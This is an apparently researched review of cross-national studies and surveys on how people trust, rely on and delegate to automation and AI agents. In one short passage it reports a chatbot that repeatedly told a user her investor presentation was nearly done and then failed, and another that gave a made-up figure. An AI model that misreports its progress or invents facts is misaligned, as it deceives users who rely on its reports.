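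The mismatch between trust and reliance was clearest among the Turkish students, who reported the least trust in the target finder but did not check its work more or follow it less than the others. They checked 42 percent of the pictures, compared with 48 percent for the Americans and 51 percent for the Taiwanese. The rates of following the aid in Chien's dissertation are nearly identical, at 66 percent for the Turkish and American students and 67 percent for the Taiwanese.

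The Turkish students accepted more false alarms and rejected more correct suggestions. Chien and colleagues conclude that they were no less reliant on the automation but used it less effectively. Other researchers had treated a lack of checking as a sign of trust, which in this experiment would have made the least trusting group look the most trusting.

Chien's dissertation offers another explanation for why the groups that checked more also trusted more. Students who look at the sharper picture find out that the aid is usually right, which would build their trust. But students chose whether to check, so the experiment can't show whether checking or trust came first.

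### Rerouting aircraft

The other job is closer to the question of how much autonomy people grant. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, compared three aids for preventing collisions, plus a control group with no aid:

- **Highlighting.** A red square marked where two aircraft would come too close. The student had to work out a new route and enter it by hand.
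- **Replanner.** The system worked out a new route and lit up a button marked "AUTO". The student could accept the route without seeing it first, enter one by hand or do nothing. Nothing on the screen explained what the problem was.
- **Replanner with highlighting.** The system offered a new route and also marked the conflict, so the student could see why it wanted to act.

In all three, about 10 percent of the warnings were false alarms. The replanner's routes always avoided the danger, but they added some distance and time. Accepting every route would have prevented all collisions between aircraft, with only a few needless detours, but no group did this.

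Chien's dissertation gives the average number of routes that students accepted:

| Aid | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanner alone | 6.6 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Replanner with highlighting | 13.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 |

Turkish students with the replanner alone accepted 22 percent of the routes offered, the lowest share, and Taiwanese students with highlighting accepted 79 percent, the highest. Those two figures imply that the system offered about 19 routes, so with the replanner alone, the Americans probably accepted about a third of them and the Taiwanese about 60 percent.

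With the replanner alone, the Taiwanese students accepted far more routes than the American or Turkish students, whose rates were close enough that the difference could be chance. When highlighting let students see the conflict, acceptance tripled in Turkey, doubled in the United States and rose by about a third in Taiwan, and the countries no longer differed detectably. Across both versions, the published statistics imply that country accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in acceptance, and highlighting accounted for about 8 percent.

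Only 30 students per country used each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The analysis also counts each student's two sessions as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The national difference with the replanner alone would still be statistically significant even if the second session had added no information ($p \approx 0.02$).

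Americans also entered more of their own route changes. With the replanner alone, they entered more than the Taiwanese, and when highlighting showed them the conflict, they entered more than either of the other groups. They accepted the system's routes about as often as the others did in that second condition, so a count of accepted routes alone would not have shown the difference. Chien's dissertation attributes the extra changes to self-confidence.

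### When trust mattered

Chien and colleagues use thermostats to explain the effect of highlighting. The owner of an ordinary thermostat can predict what it will do because it shows the temperature, the setting and whether the heating is on. Without this information, she would have to trust it. They therefore expected trust to matter most when students couldn't see the reason for a new route.

The results fit this reasonably well. The correlation between trust and the number of accepted routes was 0.30 with the replanner alone and 0.09 with highlighting. Students in all three countries also trusted the replanner alone less than the aids that marked the conflict.

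Chien and colleagues also report that the link between trust and acceptance varied by country. With the replanner alone, the correlation was 0.44 in Turkey, 0.27 in the United States and 0.17 in Taiwan. They conclude that trust guided the Turkish students strongly and the Taiwanese not at all. But the difference between the Turkish and Taiwanese correlations could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.11$, even counting every session separately). The pattern also reversed in the other job, where trust and following the target finder correlated at 0.06 in Turkey and 0.19 in Taiwan. A national tendency to act on trust should have appeared in both jobs, since the same students did them at the same time.

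Stated trust also predicted behaviour poorly in other comparisons. American and Taiwanese students trusted the replanner about equally, but the Taiwanese accepted 70 percent more of its routes. Turkish students trusted the replanner combined with highlighting less than they trusted highlighting alone, which suggests that they disliked the offer to take over even when they could see the reason for it. But they accepted its routes about as often as everyone else.

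Trust also did not follow safety very closely. Students trusted highlighting alone the most, although their aircraft were worst at avoiding hazard zones with that aid. Chien and colleagues think that the hazard zone markings were hard to see and that the red squares drew attention away from them.

### Deference or good judgment?

The Taiwanese result is the best evidence in these experiments for a national difference in how readily people cede control. It matches Chien and colleagues' prediction that people in face cultures would defer to the machine, a tendency they call "automation bias".

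However, accepting the routes was usually the right choice. The replanner never proposed a bad route, and students could watch the aircraft avoid each other after they clicked. The Taiwanese students may have deferred to authority, or they may have noticed that the system worked. The experiment could distinguish these explanations only if the replanner were sometimes wrong. The target finder was sometimes wrong, and the Taiwanese students checked it at least as often as the Americans and more often than the Turkish students, which one would not expect from people who defer to machines.

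The experiment also tested a limited kind of autonomy. The replanner changed a route only after the student clicked to approve it. Students couldn't let it reroute aircraft on its own, so the results can't show who would have done so.

### Culture or something else?

The students filled in a questionnaire about their own values, so their answers could be compared directly with Hofstede's country scores. In *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues found that the answers contradicted those scores on two of three dimensions. The Turkish students scored lowest on power distance, where Hofstede ranks Turkey highest of the three countries, and the American students scored highest on uncertainty avoidance, where he ranks the United States lowest. The Americans also scored highest on individualism, as his country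 scores predict.

Chien and colleagues suggest that age, education and experience with automation may explain the mismatch. This is plausible, but baselines on this questionnaire could also differ between countries. Either way, the mismatch weakens the hypotheses that rest on Hofstede. For instance, the prediction that Turkish students would be slow to forgive an error relied partly on their supposedly high uncertainty avoidance.

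The students' values were also only weakly correlated with their trust. Across all 360 students, general trust correlated with individualism at 0.19 and with uncertainty avoidance at 0.18, so each accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in trust. The correlation with agreeableness, a personality trait, was slightly stronger at 0.21. Within Turkey, power distance and uncertainty avoidance each correlated with trust at about 0.2 on a longer version of the trust scale. On the final nine statements, both correlations fell to 0.12 and were no longer significant.

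The groups also differed in computer experience. American students used a computer for about 25 hours a week, Taiwanese students for 31 and Turkish students for 18. In the control group, which had no help with collisions, Turkish students had a damage score of 22 for letting aircraft come too close, compared with 16 in both other countries. This suggests that they found the simulator harder to begin with. Less practice with computers, rather than honour, could explain their lower accuracy and poorer choice of suggestions.

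Chien and colleagues acknowledge that computer skills, like field of study, may have affected the results. They gave everyone the same training and measured computer use, but did not adjust the comparisons for it.

Having only one country for each type of culture is a harder problem to fix. Taiwan differs from the United States and Turkey in many ways, any of which could explain why its students clicked "AUTO" more often. If students in Japan and South Korea had also accepted the unexplained routes, while students in Mexico and Spain had refused them, the case that face and honour explain the difference would be much stronger. Later experiments with AI advice cover other countries, but they use different tasks.

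Even so, Chien and colleagues recommend more transparency, manual controls and longer training for honour cultures, and suggest that it might be unwise to introduce cars without a steering wheel in them. The advice about transparency has good support, since acceptance rose in all three countries when students could see the conflict, but there is little reason to limit it to honour cultures. American students accepted only about two more unexplained routes than Turkish students, so the same results would also support keeping the steering wheel in American cars.

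## Experiments with algorithms, robots and chatbots, 2020–2026

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to rely on a human forecaster when an algorithm would do better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. They define an algorithm as any rule or formula that makes forecasts from evidence, which includes both simple scoring systems and neural networks. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. They also cite older experiments in which people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument if it came from an "expert system", and kept this preference after seeing the system err.

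Differences in the task explain much of this conflict. Wheeler and colleagues note that people rely less on algorithms for questions they see as subjective. Nationality could also contribute, because most studies of algorithm aversion used American participants. Since 2020, several research groups have run experiments in more than one country, using algorithmic advice, machine opponents or chatbots.

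### Advice in India and the West

Liu, Kirshner and Lim (2023), in *Is algorithm aversion WEIRD?*, compared Indians and Americans in two online studies about medical and financial services. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Overall, they found no difference in how averse the two groups were to algorithms.

The reasons for aversion to algorithms differed between Americans and Indians. Some people worry that an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about their case, which psychologists call uniqueness neglect. This worry increased aversion more among Americans, while familiarity with algorithms reduced aversion more among Indians. A bank that wanted customers to accept automated advice might therefore do better to offer a free trial in India and a personalised service in the United States, even though a simple poll would show the same level of resistance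 in both countries.

Agrawal and colleagues recorded what people did with the advice. Their 351 OECD participants lived mostly in Europe, and another 302 lived in India. Each participant made four decisions with an AI expert and four with a human one, either rescuing people or limiting the deaths from a terror attack. The options traded the number of lives at stake against the chance of success. These are the average ratings implied by their regressions, with responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7:

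| Rating | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the AI expert | 5.66 | 5.22 |
| Capability of the human expert | 5.14 | 5.46 |
| Responsibility of the AI expert | 2.60 | 4.49 |
| Responsibility of the AI's programmer | 3.56 | 4.87 |
| Responsibility of the AI's seller | 3.62 | 4.72 |
| Participant's own responsibility | 5.95 | 5.85 |

OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human, while Indian participants leaned slightly the other way. The difference was small. Country accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how capable people thought the AI was, compared with about 14 percent of the variation in how responsible they held the experts. Indian participants did not simply give higher ratings to everything, since they rated the AI as less capable than OECD participants did and their own responsibility about the same.

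These opinions had no visible effect on the choice between machine and human advice. In both groups, the rates at which participants followed the AI and the human expert differed by no more than about one percentage point.

However, many participants may have ignored both experts. The expert recommended the option most likely to succeed in half of the decisions, and the option with the best expected outcome in the other half. Someone who ignored the advice and always picked the option most likely to succeed would still have agreed with the expert half the time. The Indian participants agreed about half the time throughout. The OECD participants also started at about half, but reached roughly 64 percent by the end of the terror attack scenario. The two groups seem to have differed in how much they came to use advice in general, whether or not a machine gave it.

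Agrawal and colleagues' analysis of reliance also doesn't separate out the version in which participants could only overrule the expert's decision, so it can't show whether either group was slower to overrule an AI.

Outside the laboratory, people don't always become averse to a chatbot after it makes a mistake. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent time with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One American business owner had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice was just as forgiving, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it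 in the first place."

The sample included only daily users, so it would miss people who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience, and we can't tell from these cases how common forgiveness is. They do suggest that people tolerate errors if they feel they get enough in return. Beacock and colleagues link the biggest perceived gains to unpredictability in people's lives. Users with little money or support relied on chatbots for more sensitive matters, a difference that could appear within any country.

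### Machines as partners

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked directly about autonomy. They started from a theory that people in European American settings tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings, which they act on and try to control. People in Chinese settings, according to the theory, more often see themselves as connected to their surroundings and are comfortable being influenced by them. Ge and colleagues predicted that Chinese respondents would care less about controlling AI and more about connecting with it, with African Americans in between.

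One survey covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each respondent read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or finds faults on an assembly line, and then described the ideal version. Given a choice between an AI with "little autonomy" and one with autonomy, 28 percent of European Americans, 48 percent of African Americans and 76 percent of Chinese respondents chose the one with autonomy. About half of the Chinese respondents also preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with a fifth of each American group.

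These differences are large, but the question didn't say what the AI would be free to do. For a home system, autonomy could mean turning down the heating or buying a new boiler. The same respondents also rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and the gap was much smaller. The published figures imply averages of about 4.2 out of 5 for European Americans and 3.7 for Chinese respondents, with cultural group accounting for 5 percent of the variation. Most Chinese respondents wanted an AI with autonomy, but on average they still considered human control important.

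The Chinese respondents were also nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70 percent of them were men. Younger respondents in the study tended to want more active AI. The share who wanted autonomy was 20 percentage points higher among African Americans than among European Americans. This difference is harder to attribute to nationality, since both groups live in the same country and answered in the same language.

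In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used games played for real money to compare 600 people they recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played one game once, with either another person or an AI.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each player scores more by being selfish, but both score more if they cooperate than if neither does. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do, and set it to cooperate as often as human players had.

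| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest national difference is among second players, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. Americans were much more willing to take advantage of a trusting machine than of a trusting person. The odds of cooperating with the AI were 0.17 times the odds of cooperating with a human in the United States, compared with 0.65 times in Japan, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.006$).

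Karpus and colleagues say that this exploitation is absent in Japan, which slightly overstates their result. Japanese second players also cooperated ten percentage points less with the AI, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that gap was real.

They suggest guilt as an explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. But the Japanese averages were closer to the middle of the scale for all six emotions, including happiness (5.1 in Japan, 5.7 in the United States), so some of the gap may come from a habit of avoiding extreme answers. Comparisons within each country are more reliable. Japanese players felt much the same about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting a person.

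The first player's choice is more relevant to autonomy, because that player can give up a safe payment and let the machine decide how much each side gets. Nearly the same share did so in Japan (79 percent) and the United States (78 percent), although the two countries differed in how people treated a machine that depended on them.

The AI in these games also worked for itself or for someone else, whereas an AI agent is supposed to work for its user. In LMU Munich's press release on the study, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might catch on in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. His results bear on whether other drivers would let a driverless taxi merge, but not on whether people would ride in one.

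In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes. People in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States rated the chatbot as less humanlike (3.29 out of 5 on average) than people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98). This split matches differences in income much more closely than it matches the division into dignity, face and honour cultures.

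In a second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries, the researchers varied how human the chatbot seemed. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied the speed of its replies, and was warm and chatty. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a trust game with real stakes. The humanlike design increased the number of messages people sent by a quarter of a standard deviation but had practically no effect on how many points they entrusted (0.002 of a standard deviation).

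Schimmelpfennig and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that the effects depended on culture. Brazilians said they trusted a more humanlike chatbot more. Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the human name and style but not the extra warmth. But the researchers estimated the effects of three designs on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 estimates would look significant by chance even if the designs did nothing. They call these comparisons exploratory. The best-supported finding is that the design didn't change how much people entrusted to the chatbot when the researchers pooled all six countries.

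### Confident answers in different languages

People in different countries also read AI output in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) partly separated the effects of language and nationality by testing 45 French-English, 45 German-English and 45 Japanese-English bilinguals. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

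When the answer began confidently, participants relied on it 79 percent of the time in Japanese, 66 percent in English, 62 percent in German and 55 percent in French. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hesitant answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to hedging being so common in Japanese that readers discount it.

They then estimated how often people would rely on a confident answer that was wrong:

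$$\text{risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{confident}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident})$$

The second term, the error rate, came from GPT-4o's answers to exam questions. The risk was 11.7 percent in Japanese and 7.5 percent in English, a ratio of 1.57. Japanese readers' greater reliance contributes a factor of 1.19, and GPT-4o's higher error rate in Japanese contributes 1.32, so more than half of the extra risk comes from the model. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its error rates are a poor guide to current systems, although readers' reliance may have changed less.

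If the same person relies on AI more in Japanese than in English, the wording of the model's answers could partly explain a gap in reliance between Japan and the United States. A developer could then reduce the gap by changing how the model expresses doubt, without changing anyone's attitude to machines.

### Countries compared with tasks

Countries don't rank consistently across these results. In India, Liu and colleagues found the same aversion as in the United States, and Agrawal and colleagues found less confidence in AI relative to human experts than in the OECD group. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a study by Homburg and Merkle in which Indians who saw a picture of the humanoid robot Pepper rated it higher than Americans and Germans did on measures including trust and expertise. Indians may well admire a robot and still prefer a human adviser in an emergency, and a single score for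 "openness to AI" couldn't capture both.

Results for East Asian participants are mixed. Chinese respondents wanted AI with more autonomy, Japanese players were kinder to machines, Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese, and Taiwanese students in the earlier flight simulator accepted more unexplained routes. But Japanese participants found chatbots less humanlike than Indians or Brazilians did, and were no readier than Americans to let a machine decide their payment. The favourable results also concern different things, and people who feel guilty about cheating a machine would not necessarily let it spend their money.

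The task often mattered more than the country. In Karpus and colleagues' games, rates of cooperation with an AI differed between Japan and the United States by 1, 6 or 22 percentage points, depending on the game and role. Across games and roles, those rates varied by as much as 37 points within Japan and 44 within the United States.

In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, a 2024 experiment with 1,921 people from 20 countries, people who understood statistics better trusted algorithms less than others did for high-stakes decisions, but more for low-stakes decisions involving familiar algorithms.

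The contrast between tasks and cultures is even larger for AI agents. In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, how much students wanted OpenClaw to ask first varied by more than two points between tasks. That is more than four times the half-point gap between European American and Chinese respondents in how much control over AI mattered to them. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two questions differ. Pochampally and colleagues also chose tasks that were as varied as possible, which makes a large range likely.

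The exception is Ge and colleagues' question about autonomy, where the 48-point gap between European American and Chinese respondents is larger than any of the differences between games. They combined their six scenarios, so their results don't show whether the gap would be the same for an AI that spots factory faults and one that manages someone's health. The evidence suggests that the task influences behaviour more than culture does, but it doesn't settle which has more influence on what people say they want in general.

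### Why taking advice is weak evidence about agents

People who take advice still make the final decision, so two people can treat advice the same way and still grant an agent very different amounts of autonomy.

A simple model shows how. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share $e$ of its tasks, each mistake costs $L$, and a person who checks catches a share $c$ of the mistakes. Checking costs $k$ in time and trouble. The expected cost of a task is

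$$e(1-c)L + k$$

with an approval step, and $eL$ without one. Dropping the approval step pays off if $k > ecL$.

Suppose a travel-booking agent gets 2 percent of bookings wrong, each error costs 500 euros, and users who check the bookings catch 80 percent of the errors. Requiring approval then saves an average of 8 euros per booking. A user who values the time spent on each check at 5 euros should keep the approval step, while one who values it at 10 euros should turn it off. Both would accept 98.4 percent of the bookings if they checked them, so an experiment that measured how often people accept advice would find no difference between them.

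These costs also vary between countries for reasons that have little to do with culture. Higher wages make checking more expensive, and strong refund rights make mistakes cheaper. Either could lead people to drop approval steps even if they trusted the agent no more than people elsewhere.

Responsibility also changes when an agent acts alone, because nobody has approved the final step. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that their OECD participants held the AI barely responsible because the human had the last word. Participants in India and the OECD countries differed in how much they blamed programmers and sellers. That difference had no obvious effect on advice-taking, but it could affect how much people delegate to an agent. A user who expects the seller to answer for a mistake may hand over more than one who expects to take the blame, though none of these experiments tested that.

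Advice experiments also remove some of the ordinary reasons for using AI. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, students trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they could ask it anonymously and avoid the awkwardness of approaching a person. Agrawal and colleagues' participants got the human expert's advice as quickly and privately as the AI's. If embarrassment about asking for help is stronger in some cultures, an experiment like that would miss its effect on AI use.

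None of these cross-national experiments had people in two or more countries use an agent that acted for them. Researchers have run studies in which agents act, including Pochampally and colleagues' sessions and an experiment that Wheeler and colleagues describe, in which 248 people used an agent for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. In that experiment, trust depended on the quality of the agent's plan and on how involved the user was in carrying it out. A cross-national version could use the same agent, test accounts and deliberate mistakes in each country, and record which approval steps people turned off and which they turned back on after a mistake.

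## What people in different countries say they would hand over, 2023–2026

Surveys cover far more countries than the experiments with advice and games, and some include questions about what people would hand over to AI. One of the largest dates from the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and few people had used an AI agent.

### Four roles in 35 countries

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses an online survey run by Ithra, a cultural centre in Saudi Arabia. It covers the 30,994 of 35,018 respondents who completed at least half of the questions. Respondents agreed or disagreed, "somewhat" or "strongly", with four statements about roles for AI. There was no neutral option, and anyone who at least somewhat agreed counted as willing.

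| Role | Statement | Average of 35 countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | "I would use an AI generated companion", for support in "day-to-day tasks" | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | "I would use an AI provided service such as a chatbot", to discuss "a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
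| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

The "companion" statement is about practical help, despite the word's suggestion of friendship, so it is the closest of the four to describing an AI agent. It was also the most popular. None of the statements specifies what the AI could do without asking. Parents who let an AI teach their child give up more control than a patient who lets an AI diagnose her, because she can still decide whether to take the pills, while they won't be there to check every lesson.

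In this survey the task and the country matter about equally, whereas the experiments suggested that the task usually matters more. The standard deviation between countries is 12 to 16 points, and the standard deviation between the four roles' averages is about the same. The range between countries is 38 to 53 points, depending on the role, while the average country's willingness varies by 30 points between the companion and the doctor. But the range between countries exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the two most extreme of 35 countries.

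Yankouskaya and colleagues also found that trust in online information was the best predictor of willingness. Someone one standard deviation above average on trust had a 54.5 percent chance of accepting an AI doctor, compared with 30.4 percent for someone one standard deviation below. However, the article describes the trust scale in two contradictory ways, once with 5 as complete trust and once with higher scores as less trust. If the coding followed the second description, this result would reverse. Women were less willing than men in all four roles, with a gap of 14.5 points for the doctor. Loneliness made a difference of only 0.2 points, though the researchers had expected it to draw people towards an AI companion.

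### How much of the variation lies between countries

Yankouskaya and colleagues found a gap of nearly 30 points between the most and least willing countries, even after adjusting for gender, trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness. They conclude that country has an independent influence. Readers can use their published figures to compare that influence with the differences between individuals.

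In their model, the probability $p$ that a person accepts a role depends on

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{role and measured traits} + u + v$$

where $u$ is the same for everyone in a country and $v$ is particular to the person. The variance of $u$ is 0.541. The adjusted intraclass correlation, 0.52, is the share of the remaining variation that $u$ and $v$ account for together. The rest is variation in one person's answers that nothing in the model explains, and a logistic model gives this a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. So

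$$\frac{0.541 + \mathrm{Var}(v)}{0.541 + \mathrm{Var}(v) + 3.29} = 0.52$$

and $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is about 3.02. The three parts add up to 6.85. About 8 percent of the remaining variation therefore lies between countries and about 44 percent between individuals in the same country. The other 48 percent is in how the same person answers about different roles.

Eight percent sounds negligible, but it is enough to produce noticeable gaps. The standard deviation of $u$ is $\sqrt{0.541}$, or 0.736. A person with an even chance of saying yes in an average country would have a chance of

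$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.736}} \approx 0.68$$

in a country one standard deviation more willing.

The share of willing people in a country moves less than this, because people with firm views in either direction hardly shift. With the variances above, a one standard deviation increase in $u$ raises that share from 50 percent to about 63 percent. If you picked one person at random from a country at each level, the person from the 63 percent country would be the more willing of the two only about 62 percent of the time. A company could reasonably expect more customers for an AI doctor in that country, but it could infer very little about any particular customer from her nationality.

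The 30-point gap also depends on how likely people are to accept the role in the first place. Raising $u$ by one standard deviation (0.736) adds 18 points for a person with a 50 percent chance of accepting, but only about 5 points for a person at 89 percent, the estimate for men and the companion role. With that standard deviation, the gap across 35 countries would normally be more than 60 points for people near 50 percent, so the 30-point figure probably describes a role that most people accept.

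### Who has used AI that acts

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 18,152 adults in 23 markets. It found that 84 percent had used AI in the previous six months and 16 percent had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention.

That 16 percent covers very different uses of AI. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 10 percent had used an agent to buy something, 11 percent had let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases, 11 percent had let it handle finances and banking tasks, and 9 percent had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. People can only take a driverless taxi where a company operates one, so part of any national difference reflects which services are available. Respondents also had to judge what counted as AI acting without intervention, and some may have been thinking of an ordinary automatic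 payment.

EY classes the markets as Pioneer, Transitional or Lagging. The last row of this table is calculated from the two rows above the training figures.

| | Pioneer | Transitional | Lagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Mainland China, Hong Kong, India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, UAE, Brazil, Mexico | Singapore, United States, Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Denmark, Norway | Japan, Canada, United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Sweden, Finland |
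| Used AI | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Used autonomous AI | 24% | 13% | 11% |
| Had significant AI training or education | 36% | 19% | 15% |
| Autonomous users as a share of AI users | 26% | 16% | 14% |

More people in Pioneer markets use AI of any kind, but that explains little of the gap in autonomous AI use. If AI users in Pioneer markets had used autonomous AI at the same rate as those in Lagging markets, about 13 percent of people in Pioneer markets would have used it, rather than 24 percent. EY attributes the difference to hands-on experience and training. That is plausible, but people who are already keen on AI may also be more likely to sign up for training.

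EY's groups fit the theory of dignity, face and honour poorly. Half of the Pioneer markets are in the Gulf or Latin America, where the theory implies that people should be the most reluctant because these are honour cultures. Every Lagging market except Japan is in northern Europe or is a mainly English-speaking country, although people in dignity cultures should start with more trust. A single "Asian" attitude to delegation would not explain the results either, since China and South Korea are in the Pioneer group, Japan is in the Lagging group and Singapore is in between.

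However, the group labels are a poor guide to how much people delegate in each country. They reflect general use of AI and feelings about it as well, and some of the figures for single countries don't follow the group order:

| Market | EY's group | Used autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Pioneer | 16% |
| Singapore | Transitional | 15% |
| Australia | Lagging | 14% |
| Canada | Lagging | 13% |
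| Norway | Transitional | 10% |
| New Zealand | Lagging | 10% |

South Korea and Singapore are in different groups but differ by only one point on this measure, which is within sampling error for samples of 1,000 and 502. Asia Business Daily's *EY Korea* (2026) puts general AI use at 86 percent in South Korea, and EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) puts it at 84 percent in Singapore. Australia and EY's Canadian sample, both in the Lagging group, score higher than Norway. Without South Korea, the Pioneer average would be about 25 percent, so most of the gap between the groups must come from other Pioneer markets.

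The order of countries also changes with the task. EY asked whether people would prefer AI to act alone, assist them or not be involved in everyday situations. Across all markets, the share who chose AI acting alone ranged from 14 percent for investment decisions to 36 percent for redeeming discounts. In Singapore, 44 percent would let it sort out a customer service problem, compared with 28 percent in New Zealand. But 36 percent of New Zealanders would let it apply discounts at the checkout, compared with 33 percent of Singaporeans.

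People in countries where AI use is low may still want to make fewer decisions. When EY asked what people hoped to gain from organisations using AI, 29 percent of Australians and 27 percent of New Zealanders chose having fewer decisions to make, compared with 25 percent across all 23 markets.

### Mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan

A smaller survey found a larger difference between places that share much more of their culture. The market research firm Blackbox surveyed 1,050 people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan in April 2026. Sumsub's *Four in Ten Greater China Consumers Report Negative Experiences* (2026) reports that 37 percent of respondents in mainland China had delegated actions to an AI agent in the first quarter of the year, compared with 20 percent in Taiwan and 15 percent in Hong Kong. Sumsub paid for the survey and sells a service that verifies AI agents, so it benefits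 if people worry about unverified ones.

Answers from Taiwan and Hong Kong are much closer to each other than to those from mainland China. A theory that treats all three as face cultures can't explain this difference. Sumsub's *Building Trust as AI Agents Take Hold* (2026) suggests a more practical reason, that people in mainland China already message, shop and pay within a few large apps. Giving an agent access to an app that holds their contacts and wallet is a small step, while people who use a different company for each service have more to set up.

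The survey found hardly any difference in what people want. In mainland China, 73 percent wanted to review and approve an AI's actions before they happened, compared with 78 percent in Hong Kong. If Blackbox divided its sample about equally between the three places, a five-point gap could easily be chance, but the 22-point gap in delegation could not. Since 37 percent of mainland respondents had delegated actions and 73 percent wanted to approve them, at least 10 percent must be in both groups. Their answers are consistent if their agents asked for approval before acting. The 37 percent figure therefore shows how many people use agents, but not how much autonomy those agents have.

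It may not even show that very well. Only 42 percent of the mainland respondents and 45 percent of those in Hong Kong could pick out an AI agent from real examples. Across the whole sample, 44 percent reported a bad outcome linked to using an agent, a larger share than had delegated an action in any of the three places. Some of these outcomes, such as data leaks, don't require an agent to act, but many respondents probably also used "agent" to mean any chatbot.

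### Almost everyone wants the agent to ask

Many people outside these three places also want approval steps. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a survey about agents in high-stakes situations, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment. About eight in ten people preferred a system that asks permission first, even if it works more slowly. The survey questioned 1,032 people in August 2025, according to the organization's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.

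The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, also reports regional differences. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes trust in AI companies as "high" in Asia and trust in government as lower, with the reverse in Europe. It adds that the amount of oversight people ask for often follows which of the two they trust. However, the "high" Asian figure is 31.9 percent, slightly below the worldwide figure of about 34 percent over the year in the Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. The Project can also compare regions only roughly and countries hardly at all, because each round has around a thousand respondents and the year's rounds covered 70 countries. If the evidence were stronger, trust in specific institutions would be an interesting alternative to Hofstede's dimensions, which concern general values.

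In Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, only one in ten respondents was fully comfortable with an agent acting independently, including on financial decisions. Nearly half (47 percent) wanted to approve every financial transaction by hand. Asked what they would do if an agent booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date, 14 percent said they would stop using it, 55 percent would keep it for tasks that don't involve money, and 31 percent would carry on as before. These answers are guesses about an imagined mistake, but daily chatbot users in Beacock and colleagues' study also forgave some expensive failures.

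About eight in ten people in every sample want to be asked for approval, which leaves little room for countries to differ. It is also easy to say you want to approve every payment when you haven't had to deal with forty requests in a day. Answers might differ more between countries if pollsters asked how many interruptions people would put up with, or how much money an agent could spend before it had to stop.

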